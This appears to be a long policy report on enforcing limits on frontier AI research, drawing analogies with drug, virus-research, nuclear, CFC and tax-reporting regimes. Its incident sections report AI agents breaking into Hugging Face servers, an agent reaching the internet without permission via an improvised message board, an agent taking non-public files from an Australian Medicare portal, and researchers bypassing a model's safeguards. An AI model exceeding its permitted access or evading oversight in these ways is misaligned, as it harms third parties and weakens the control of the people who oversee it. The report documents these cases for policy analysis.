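The Federal Analogue Act covers molecules that nobody has made yet, but a court has to decide each case, often after hearing chemists disagree about what counts as similar. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado found the law too vague to apply to a stimulant called AET, partly because the government's own chemists disagreed about it. The DEA banned AET by name the next year. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the substance was illegal, or at least knew the features that made it illegal.

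The standard did not stop the next wave of fentanyl variants. Acetylfentanyl killed 14 people in Rhode Island in the spring of 2013, but the DEA did not list it until July 2015, when dealers were already selling several other variants. In February 2018 the agency tried a third kind of definition, banning fentanyl-related substances as a class defined by five types of change to the fentanyl molecule. A chemist can tell from the structure alone whether a new substance belongs to the class, so the definition is nearly as clear as a list but covers thousands of possible substances.

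The ban seems to have reduced trafficking in the substances it covered. The Government Accountability Office reported that law enforcement encounters with them fell by about 90% between 2016–2017 and 2018–2019. But traffickers still had ordinary fentanyl, and some turned to nitazenes, opioids with a different structure that the ban did not cover. The ban also applied to substances that might be harmless or medically useful, and scientists complained that it made them hard to study.

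The DEA's temporary order banned the whole class less than six weeks after the agency gave public notice. Congress extended the order repeatedly and took more than seven years to make it permanent, in the HALT Fentanyl Act of July 2025, which also simplified the paperwork for researchers.

### Risky virus research

In 2011, two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made versions of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that an accident with such a virus could start a pandemic. Defenders replied that the work showed which natural mutations to watch for.

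In October 2014, the American government paused new funding for research that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later let 10 continue.

A review framework replaced the pause in December 2017. Under it, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services was to review proposals likely to create an enhanced version of a potential pandemic pathogen (one likely to spread widely among people and make them seriously ill). By 2022 the panel had reviewed only three projects. It relied on referrals from the funding agency, NIH, whose staff first decided which experiments were likely to produce such a pathogen. The framework did not cover work on vaccines or on tracking natural viruses.

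The government's biosecurity advisers did not think the small number of reviews meant that few scientists were proposing dangerous work. In January 2023 they recommended a broader definition and an end to the blanket exemptions. A policy issued in May 2024 adopted much of their advice and gave universities a year to prepare. The day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. His order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime, so the restriction began before anyone had worked out in detail what it covered.

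The replacement policy took almost 15 months. It is dated July 20, 2026, and the NIH announced it on July 28, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). It replaces lists of pathogens with a test of risk. Federal money may not support research on any biological agent if the research "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of several outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible or harder to detect, and the result could seriously harm society. Work that might meet this definition can still receive federal money after a review that includes an independent body.

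In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the US policy's case-by-case review of doubtful projects, because no list can anticipate everything that biologists will try. He also notes that the policy allows research done entirely on a computer, except work involving foreign entities "of concern", and that it doesn't define that phrase or specify the countries it covers.

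Because the test is broad, institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must now assess all their research in the field, including projects that nobody considers risky, and they can lose up to five years of funding for a false certification. Agencies had until November 2026 to explain how they would apply the policy. If a ban on AI research also relied on predicted results, developers would face a similar burden, but they would have to assess thousands of small experiments a week, compared with a few hundred grant proposals a year.

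### How long the repairs took

The table shows the time between a gap becoming publicly known and the first broad attempt to close it. The starting dates involve some judgment, because specialists often see a problem before the public does.

| Gap | Became known | Repair | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips with slower links | November 2022 | New thresholds, October 2023 | 11 months |
| The H20 chip | November 2023 | License requirement, April 2025, soon relaxed | 17 months |
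| Unlisted fentanyl variants | December 1979 | Analogue Act, October 1986 | 82 months |
| Second wave of fentanyl variants | Spring 2013 | Class ban, February 2018 | About 58 months |
| Narrow review of virus research | January 2023 | New policy, July 2026 | 42 months |

The Volcker Rule was therefore not the only ban that was slow to fix. The quickest fix required a single department to change published numbers, and the slowest required Congress to pass a law. An AI statute that let an agency revise its definitions would be closer to the quickest case. But the H20 case shows that this power is of little use while the government can't decide what it wants.

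Evasion was common too. Nvidia and the underground chemists redesigned their products, while others relabeled existing ones. Around 2010, shops sold synthetic stimulants as "bath salts" marked "not for human consumption", because the Analogue Act applies only to substances meant for people to take. In a case that prosecutors announced in December 2025, smugglers replaced the labels on Nvidia chips with those of a made-up company called Sandkyan.

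Some people responded to bans by moving the activity elsewhere. After China banned fentanyl-related substances as a class in 2019, direct shipments to the United States fell and Mexican criminal groups made more of the drug from Chinese ingredients. Chinese AI companies rented restricted chips in data centers abroad, which was generally legal because the US Commerce Department had long held that using a computer remotely is not an export. The department asked for advice on this in October 2023, but a bill to give it authority over remote access was still pending at the end of June 2026 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026), so the gap had been open for at least 32 months.

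Virus research fits this pattern less well. Scientists had little need to disguise or move their projects because the funding agency rarely sent any for review. The main weakness was that officials with a stake in the research decided whether a project met the definition.

### Europe's postponed AI rules

The European Union's AI Act ran into delays before anyone could evade its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and these duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus.

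The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the deadline. It postponed the main duties to December 2, 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices to August 2, 2028. The Observer (2026) reports that each member state also got an extra year, until August 2027, to set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test systems under supervision.

The main duties will therefore begin 16 months late and more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. Companies that bet on a delay avoided the early spending of those that prepared for August 2026. But these duties cover many businesses and need detailed standards. A rule for five to ten frontier developers could be much shorter, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which affect far fewer companies, began on schedule in August 2025.

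### When governments act quickly

In 1984 Congress allowed the attorney general to ban a drug temporarily if it poses an imminent hazard to public safety. The government has to publish a notice and wait at least 30 days, but it can skip most of the usual scientific review. The DEA used this power to ban MDMA, or ecstasy, in 1985, about a month after announcing the ban, and later used it against the fentanyl class. A temporary ban now lasts two years and can be extended for a third, so officials have to make the full case for a permanent ban before then or let the temporary one lapse.

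The Commerce Department can move faster still by privately informing a company by letter that a particular export needs a license, without first publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has used these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, often before a public restriction. Nvidia received one about its A100 and H100 chips six weeks before the October 2022 rule.

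In June 2026 the department sent such a letter about AI models. On June 9 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. On June 12 the department barred foreign nationals everywhere from using either model without a license. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. The government let some American organizations return to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

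The government was concerned by a report from Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the risks that the models "now presented" when he announced the end of the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The emergency order produced a change in safeguards in less than three weeks.

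In exchange, companies lost much of their predictability. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the national security concern, and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders couldn't judge the dispute because the government had not published its reasons.

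The legal basis was also unclear. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and that it now counted remote access as an export, contrary to its own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Other companies that sold AI services to foreigners could not tell whether they needed licenses too. DW reported that OpenAI was asked that month, but not ordered, to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

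The only standing process at the time was voluntary. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) describes the executive order of early June as a framework under which willing companies give the government access to models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the improvised suspension had convinced him that Washington needed a permanent body. In July he proposed one modeled on the industry-funded organization that regulates American stockbrokers.

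The drug power is the better model for an AI law because it is nearly as fast, but the government has to publish a notice before it acts, and the ban expires. The June letter shows that the US government can stop people from using a named model within hours. It is weaker evidence that officials could quickly restrict a kind of research, because it concerned one company and a released product that another company had tested. The letter did apply within the developer, since it covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but an American employee could have kept using Mythos 5 to build its successor.

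### The delays against the pace of AI

One way to judge these delays is to ask how much AI would change while officials worked. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR estimated that the time horizon of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. If that pace held, the growth during a delay would be:

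growth = 2^(delay in months ÷ 3.6)

Over the 11 months it took to revise the chip thresholds, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^3.06, or a little over 8. The best public models in November 2026 had a horizon of up to 27 hours, so 11 months later it would be about 225 hours, or between five and six working weeks. The last column of the table uses a slower pace, the doubling time of about seven months that METR (2026) gives for its original data from 2019 to 2025.

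| Delay | Months | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency drug ban | 1 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Revised chip thresholds | 11 | 8 times | 3 times |
| Postponement of the EU's main high-risk duties | 16 | 22 times | 5 times |
| Volcker Rule, from statute to final rule | 41 | 2,700 times | 58 times |
| Broader policy on virus research | 42 | 3,300 times | 64 times |

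As an illustration rather than a forecast, the faster pace would turn a 27-hour horizon into about 36 years of full-time work over 41 months, far beyond anything METR can test. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that METR's doubling times moved by less than 10% under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. But because errors compound, even a 10% change in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the growth over 41 months anywhere from about 1,300 to 6,400 times.

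A longer horizon also doesn't mean AI can do everything a person could do in that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's test tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can grade, and that models do worse on messier work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that the tasks AI can handle inside those companies are much shorter than METR's trend implies, and that the gap is widening. If Naam is right, even the slower column may overstate the change a regulator would face.

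Even at the slower pace, a delay is more likely to make an AI rule obsolete than a drug law. Alpha-methylfentanyl was no stronger in 1986 than in 1979, so the Analogue Act still fitted the problem despite being late. A delay would do the most harm to AI rules that list training methods or set compute thresholds. But a rule that bars a company from using a model for capabilities research until 60 days after training could keep the same wording through several generations of models.

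## Can a violation be seen from outside the company?

Even if a rule's wording stays the same through several generations of models, someone still has to notice when a company breaks it. If the company has no duty to report, the evidence has to come from a source it doesn't control. Violations of older bans vary enormously in how much of this evidence they leave.

### Nuclear tests and a banned gas

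An underground nuclear explosion sends tremors through rock to instruments in other countries. The 1996 test-ban treaty has a monitoring network, with 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. They record seismic waves and sound in the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. The network can detect explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to CTBTO (2026), the organization that runs it. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, and would have done so even if North Korea had not announced them.

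Smaller explosions are open to dispute. In February 2026, the United States accused China of a secret test on June 22, 2020. The network had recorded two tiny seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, in the region of China's Lop Nur test site. The CTBTO said both were far below 500 tonnes and nobody could confidently establish their cause from this data alone. A country can also muffle a blast by detonating it in a large underground cavity.

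Seismologists can detect smaller explosions near known test sites, where they can compare a new signal with old ones. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* cites two experts who put the detection limit there at the equivalent of a few tons of TNT or less. Settling the hard cases still requires access to the site. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would give inspectors that access, but only once it enters into force, and nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so.

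The ban on CFC-11 shows that outsiders can detect signs of a violation that no country has reported. CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers used in insulating foam and refrigerators. The Montreal Protocol phased out its production by 2010. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but its concentration in the air should have fallen steadily. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that since 2012 the concentration had been falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that global emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than before, give or take 5,000, although countries were reporting almost no production.

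Two monitoring stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, then helped to locate the source. The scientists explain in Dialogue Earth that they used weather data to model how pollution travels, and traced the gas they measured back to where it came from. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) reports that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* gives the global increase as 11,000 to 17,000 tonnes, so the region accounted for roughly half of it.

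Investigators on the ground had already found the likely users. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* describes widespread illegal use of the gas by foam makers, mainly in the same provinces. Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants, and by 2019 the region's emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

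Outsiders therefore exposed an undeclared violation, but it took them about six years. They could not find where the rest of the increase came from, and The Conversation (2019) points to gaps in the monitoring network. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* notes that an exemption still lets companies make CFCs as an ingredient for other chemicals. Scientists have to estimate how much gas escapes from this legal production and from old equipment before they can call the remainder a violation.

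### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or stockpiling germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then greatly expanded its secret program, partly through a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

The Soviet biological weapons program left a trace in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. Stronger evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed. The equipment was weak evidence, because a fermenter that grows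 anthrax for a weapon looks much like one that grows bacteria for a vaccine.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, member countries declare their stockpiles and the plants that handle certain chemicals, and international inspectors check both. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection system is weaker against weapons that a country doesn't declare. Inspectors confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and Britain blamed Russia. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

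*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses this convention as one model for a system that could stop large training runs. The convention's approach suits such runs because they need large buildings full of specialized equipment, which governments can list and visit. The rest of AI research is more like biology, because the same staff use the same chips and code for both forbidden and permitted work.

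### What outsiders can observe

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to track. A few factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that most of the world's AI computing capacity sits in relatively few large data centers. Satellites can photograph these sites, and local utilities know how much power they use. If each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, a site with 100,000 of them draws 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 average American homes use.

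Outsiders can estimate who has enough chips to break a rule. These estimates are less accurate when chips change hands illegally, as the estimates of smuggling into China show.

Learning what the chips are doing is much harder. Demand from customers tends to rise and fall with the time of day, while a large pretraining run keeps its chips busy around the clock. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), think that measurements such as power use may distinguish developing a model from serving it to customers, but are too coarse to check compliance with a rule against a specific type of development. Reinforcement learning makes even development and serving harder to tell apart, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time generating answers, as it does when it serves customers.

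A banned training run may also be short. The MIRI drafters' figures imply that an H100 performs about 10^15 training operations a second, so 100,000 chips would perform 10^20. At that rate:

- a run of 10^26 operations takes about 12 days;
- a run of 10^25, the threshold for the Sanders–Casar pause, takes about 28 hours;
- a run of 10^24, the limit in the MIRI draft, takes less than three hours.

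Satellite images might help identify a site capable of all three runs, but nobody could pick out a three-hour run from a month of electricity bills.

Cloud companies hold better records. A company that rents chips to an AI developer knows how many it supplied, when and for how long, though not usually what the developer did with them. But governments see these records only if the cloud company volunteers them or the law requires them. Such a law would still require disclosure, but from the supplier instead of the developer. It also wouldn't cover developers that own their data centers, since they have no cloud supplier to report on them.

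Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale. If it is far better than a predecessor released only a few weeks earlier, they may suspect that the company used forbidden methods. But a clever human idea could produce the same jump, and by then any forbidden work would be over.

Some violations leave almost no physical trace. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips used 500 of them to run its newest model on capabilities research during a waiting period. Those chips would use 0.5% of the site's power, well within its ordinary fluctuations. If the developer had been running an older model of the same size on them, its power use might not change at all. New algorithms are even harder to observe from outside, because an engineer can memorize one.

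The table applies these observations to four rules.

| Rule | What outsiders can observe | What they can't observe |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Who has enough chips and power for one | Whether a site is training or serving customers, and whether several sites share one run |
| Compute share | Roughly how many chips a company has | How it divides them, and whether its customers are genuine |
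| Waiting period | When a model goes on sale, and how good it is | When training ended, and which model did the research |
| Ban on automated research | How quickly better models appear | Whether people or AI agents chose and ran the experiments |

Outside observation works best for the training ban, but even there it mostly identifies who could break the rule. For the compute share, small errors in counting chips matter a great deal. Under the AI Futures Project's 5% limit, a company with a million chips could use 50,000 for capabilities. A 10% error in an outsider's count of its chips would be 100,000 chips, twice the allowance.

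The waiting period has the opposite problem. Its terms are precise, but the evidence of a violation is inside the company. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate a substantial part of AI research "without external visibility", so outsiders might not know that a ban on such research had become relevant.

### Monitored data centers

Plans for international agreements on AI include tools meant to produce better evidence of violations. These tools are designed for governments that don't trust each other, but most would also work on a company.

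Scher and colleagues propose first locating the chips through supply-chain tracking, mandatory reports, intelligence work and inspections. Countries would then gather large groups of chips into monitored data centers, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might do some of the checking and allow fewer inspections.

Baker and colleagues borrow a method from nuclear inspections, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks a plant against the design its owner submitted. Similar checks could show that a data center has no hidden room full of undeclared chips. Security cameras, which most large data centers already have, could help inspectors confirm that nobody removed chips or tampered with monitoring equipment.

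Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a developer could split a large training run among several small data centers that look harmless. As techniques for doing this improve, even sites with only hundreds of chips may be hard to exempt. Some of the checks it considers, such as limits on how fast chips exchange data, also depend on companies continuing to train models roughly as they do now.

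If simple measurements were not enough, governments could demand to see every workload in full, or check that chips ran only approved models. Inspectors could not enforce a 60-day waiting period just by leaving the new model off the approved list, because the company may legally sell that model during the wait and could serve customers and its own researchers from the same chips. The monitor would also have to record who sent each request and what it was for.

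Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, countries could switch off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. That would remove most of the doubt about compliance, but it would also stop customers from using existing models.

Most of this verification requires the company to disclose information to outsiders, such as chip reports, building plans, camera footage and workload data, even if the public never sees it. Without disclosure, inspectors would have only satellite images, intelligence, suppliers' public statements, power measurements taken outside the fence and tips from insiders. A device that reported only "training" or "not training" would protect confidentiality much better than a full log of the company's work, but the company would still have to let somebody install it.

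Verification also has to happen early, because a finished model is easy to copy and hide. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett concludes that a government could probably never prove to others that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. A national regulator would have the same trouble confirming that a company had obeyed an order to destroy a model that came from forbidden research.

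### Employees who report violations

Scher and colleagues would check compliance with their proposed limits on research partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Barnett adds that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret project without anyone noticing.

Whistleblowers matter most for violations that leave no physical trace. An engineer knows whether her team used the new model last week, and the company can't filter what she knows before it reaches a regulator. She may also have messages or logs to prove it. A detailed tip can give investigators grounds for a search warrant, though what they find depends on the records the company kept.

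The chance that somebody reports depends heavily on how many people know. If *n* people know about a violation, and each independently has a probability *q* of reporting it, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − q)^*n*

If each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 87% when 200 people know and less than 10% when only 10 know.

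Automated research therefore weakens this source of evidence while making it more necessary. A company that once needed 200 engineers for a project might need 10 people and several thousand agents. Barnett notes that interviews with human researchers would also become less useful.

The formula is optimistic even for large teams, because colleagues don't act independently. They often believe in the same work, fear the same employer and have a financial stake in its success. Biopreparat had thousands of employees, yet no senior insider defected for about 15 years. Soviet scientists risked far worse than American engineers do, but American companies can also make speaking out expensive. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees at risk of losing shares they had already earned if they criticized the company.

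A whistleblower also has to recognize a violation. An engineer can tell that her team used a model 20 days into a 60-day wait if she knows when training ended. She would find it much harder to judge whether an experiment would "materially advance" the world toward superintelligence, which is the test in the MIRI draft. Legal protection for whistleblowers can't increase the number of people who know of a violation, though it would make each of them more likely to report it.

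### How two incidents became public

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how outsiders learn about events inside an AI company. In both, an unreleased model did things OpenAI had not intended, though neither incident broke a rule of the kind discussed here.

In July, AI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The company's own security monitoring, which uses AI to sort alerts, detected the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described more than 17,000 recorded events and correctly identified the attacker as a system of autonomous AI agents. But the company did not know which model the agents used, or whether it was commercial or available for anyone to download.

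OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models were responsible, five days after the victim's disclosure. According to its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on July 19 led staff to investigate, and they connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

An earlier part of the episode more closely resembles breaking an activity rule, because it happened inside OpenAI. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. Outsiders learned of this from OpenAI's report on August 26, about three months later.

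In the second incident, even the victim noticed nothing. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent with instructions to research medical spending got into a portal that the agency Services Australia runs for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, and retrieved files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released to parliament:

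- By August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident after a review covering billions of agent runs.
- On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, using an inbox for security tips from the public.
- The agency's security staff began to deal with the email about 36 hours later.
- The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds that OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving models on September 16 without appearing to mention this case. OpenAI's reporting framework puts incidents that affect third parties on a slower track. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI told the Australian government it had spent the time between discovering the incident and giving notice "validating and investigating the facts".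 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay far too long, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that his government would also investigate why its own systems had missed the breach.

The Australian public learned of the breach only because OpenAI chose to search its old records and send an email reporting what it found. The company deserves some credit for this. In both incidents the agents accessed somebody else's servers, and it still took OpenAI's internal records to establish who was responsible. A developer that used a new model too early for its own research would leave no such victim outside the company.

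### How large a fine would have to be

A small chance of detection can still deter a company if the penalty is large enough. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic calculation in 1968. If *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule, *p* is the chance that it gets caught and *F* is the fine, then a company that cares only about money will obey when:

p × F > G, or F > G ÷ p

Suppose a developer has just trained a new model under a law with a 60-day waiting period. Using the model immediately would bring its next product to market one month sooner, earning it an extra $300 million in profit, which it would keep even if the government later fined it. The table uses three assumed chances of detection. Nobody has measured them, but their order follows from the evidence available in each case.

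| Evidence available | Assumed chance of detection | Smallest fine that deters |
|---|---|---|
| Outside observation only | 2% | $15 billion |
| Outside observation and whistleblowers | 20% | $1.5 billion |
| Company records and embedded evaluators | 75% | $400 million |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would impose a fine of at least $1 million a day for breaking its ban on deployment. At that minimum, the fine for all 60 days in the example would be $60 million, so the developer would still profit even if it were certain to be caught.

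Slow detection makes the necessary fine larger. If the government took six years to find the violation, as scientists did with CFC-11, a company that discounts future costs by 10% a year would treat a $15 billion fine as if it were about $8.5 billion. The fine would have to be almost $27 billion to deter the company as much as an immediate $15 billion fine would. Many companies couldn't pay that, and a court would hesitate to impose it for a few weeks of forbidden research, especially if the evidence came mostly from electricity use and the timing of a product.

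Taking away the gain helps much more when detection is likely. Suppose the regulator could cancel the whole benefit of a violation it discovered, for example by delaying the next product by a month. The company would then gain only if it escaped detection, and the smallest fine that deters becomes:

F > G × (1 − p) ÷ p

The necessary fine falls from $400 million to $100 million when the chance of detection is 75%, but only from $15 billion to $14.7 billion when the chance is 2%.

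A developer caught breaking the rules might lose government contracts, customers and employees as well as paying a fine, which weakens the case for requiring disclosure. If those losses came to $2 billion, a 20% chance of detection would mean an expected loss of $400 million. That exceeds the $300 million gain, so the company would obey even without a fine. On these assumptions, credible whistleblowers could provide most of the detection needed. With a 2% chance, the expected loss would be only $40 million, so outside observation alone would still fail to deter the company. Prison sentences could also deter the managers who make the decision, since most of the profit would go to shareholders, but prosecutors would have to prove what each manager knew.

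The company's gain from a violation is the most uncertain number in the calculation. A company that expects the first developer of superintelligence to dominate the world economy might value a month's lead at $30 billion instead of $300 million. Even if detection were certain, deterring that company would take a fine of more than $30 billion, and the company might assume that no government could collect it after the company had won. A regulator would therefore have to stop the forbidden work while it was in progress, and it could not determine when to act from satellite images and electricity records.

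## What reporting duties add, and where they fail

A company that breaks a waiting period usually knows it has. A reporting duty is meant to get that information to a regulator while the work is still going on. Suppose a developer under a 60-day waiting period has to notify a regulator within three days of finishing training, then report each month which jobs each of its models has done. The head of research signs the reports, and the company keeps the logs they are based on.

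Under a reporting duty, the company has to keep records it might otherwise never have made. The reports also give the regulator a baseline. If older models normally do most of the research, and their share halves just after the company finishes a new model, the regulator can ask what replaced them. Because the head of research signed the report, they have a personal reason to find out before the regulator asks.

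The duty also creates an offense that is easier to prove than the forbidden research. Suppose the company uses the new model for capabilities research on day 30. It can admit this, leave it out of the report or send no report. If it sends no report, a prosecutor only has to show that it missed the deadline, whereas punishing the research itself may require proving what the experiments were for. Leaving the research out of the report is harder to prove than sending no report, because someone has to find a record that contradicts what the company reported. But anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency faces up to five years in prison.

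A higher chance of detection also means a smaller fine is enough to deter the company. The Volcker Rule offers some evidence for this, since researchers credited its reporting requirement with at least half of the fall in banks' stock market risk.

### Reporting tax schemes

American tax law has used this method since the early 2000s. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publishes descriptions of schemes it considers abusive, known as listed transactions. A taxpayer who uses one, or something substantially similar, must describe it on a form filed with the tax return. The advisers who sell the scheme must also report it, keep a list of their clients, and hand over the list within 20 business days if the IRS asks.

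A company must report a listed scheme even if a court later decides the scheme was legal. A company that doesn't report owes a penalty of 75% of the tax it saved, up to $200,000, even if the scheme works. If the scheme fails, the penalty on the unpaid tax rises from 20% to 30%. The IRS also has at least a year after it learns of the scheme to collect the tax, even if the usual time limit has passed.

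Suppose a company saves $10 million with a scheme that a court would reject. If it discloses the scheme, it can expect to pay $12 million, made up of the tax and a $2 million penalty. If it says nothing and the IRS finds out, it pays $13.2 million. But if the IRS finds only one silent company in ten, silent companies pay an average of $1.32 million. The penalty for silence is therefore much too small to make companies disclose on its own. The client lists matter because the IRS can compare them with tax returns to find the companies that said nothing.

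Those lists helped the IRS pursue Son of BOSS, a scheme that created artificial losses for wealthy people. The IRS obtained client lists from the promoters, offered a settlement in 2004, and had collected more than $3.2 billion by March 2005.

Reporting did less against another scheme, in which investors bought shares in a piece of land, gave up the right to build on it and deducted an inflated estimate of that right's value. The IRS listed these deals in December 2016, but the deductions still grew from about $6 billion for 2016 to about $9 billion for 2018. Officials could see this in the reports, but most of the deals stopped only after Congress capped the deduction at the end of 2022.

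The list was also harder to update than the IRS had assumed. In *Mann Construction v. United States* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could not add a scheme by publishing a notice without first asking for public comments. The IRS had to list the land deals again through a formal regulation, which it finished in October 2024. An AI regulator adding a new training method to a list would face the same procedure unless Congress exempted it.

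Companies can avoid a reporting duty when they control what triggers it. Since 2010, large companies have had to report doubtful tax positions to the IRS if they have set aside money for those positions in their accounts. The accounting researcher Erin Towery found in 2017 that companies responded by setting aside less money, but did not claim fewer tax benefits. An AI law that required a report whenever a developer judged its new model "significantly" more capable would give developers a similar incentive to avoid making that judgment.

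### What AI developers must report

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws that require frontier developers to report on safety. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. The table omits the Illinois law, which mainly adds a requirement that developers undergo audits.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code of practice) |
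|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10^25 operations |
| What | A safety framework, a report on each released model, summaries of risk from internal use, and serious incidents | A safety framework and serious incidents, among other things | The existence of a covered model, a safety framework, a report on each model, and serious incidents |
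| To whom | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Mainly the European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

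California's law comes closest to covering automated research. A large developer must explain in its framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. If it redacts a published document, it must explain why and keep the unredacted version for five years.

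The European code is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act are binding. The Commission can demand documents from a developer and fine it for misleading answers.

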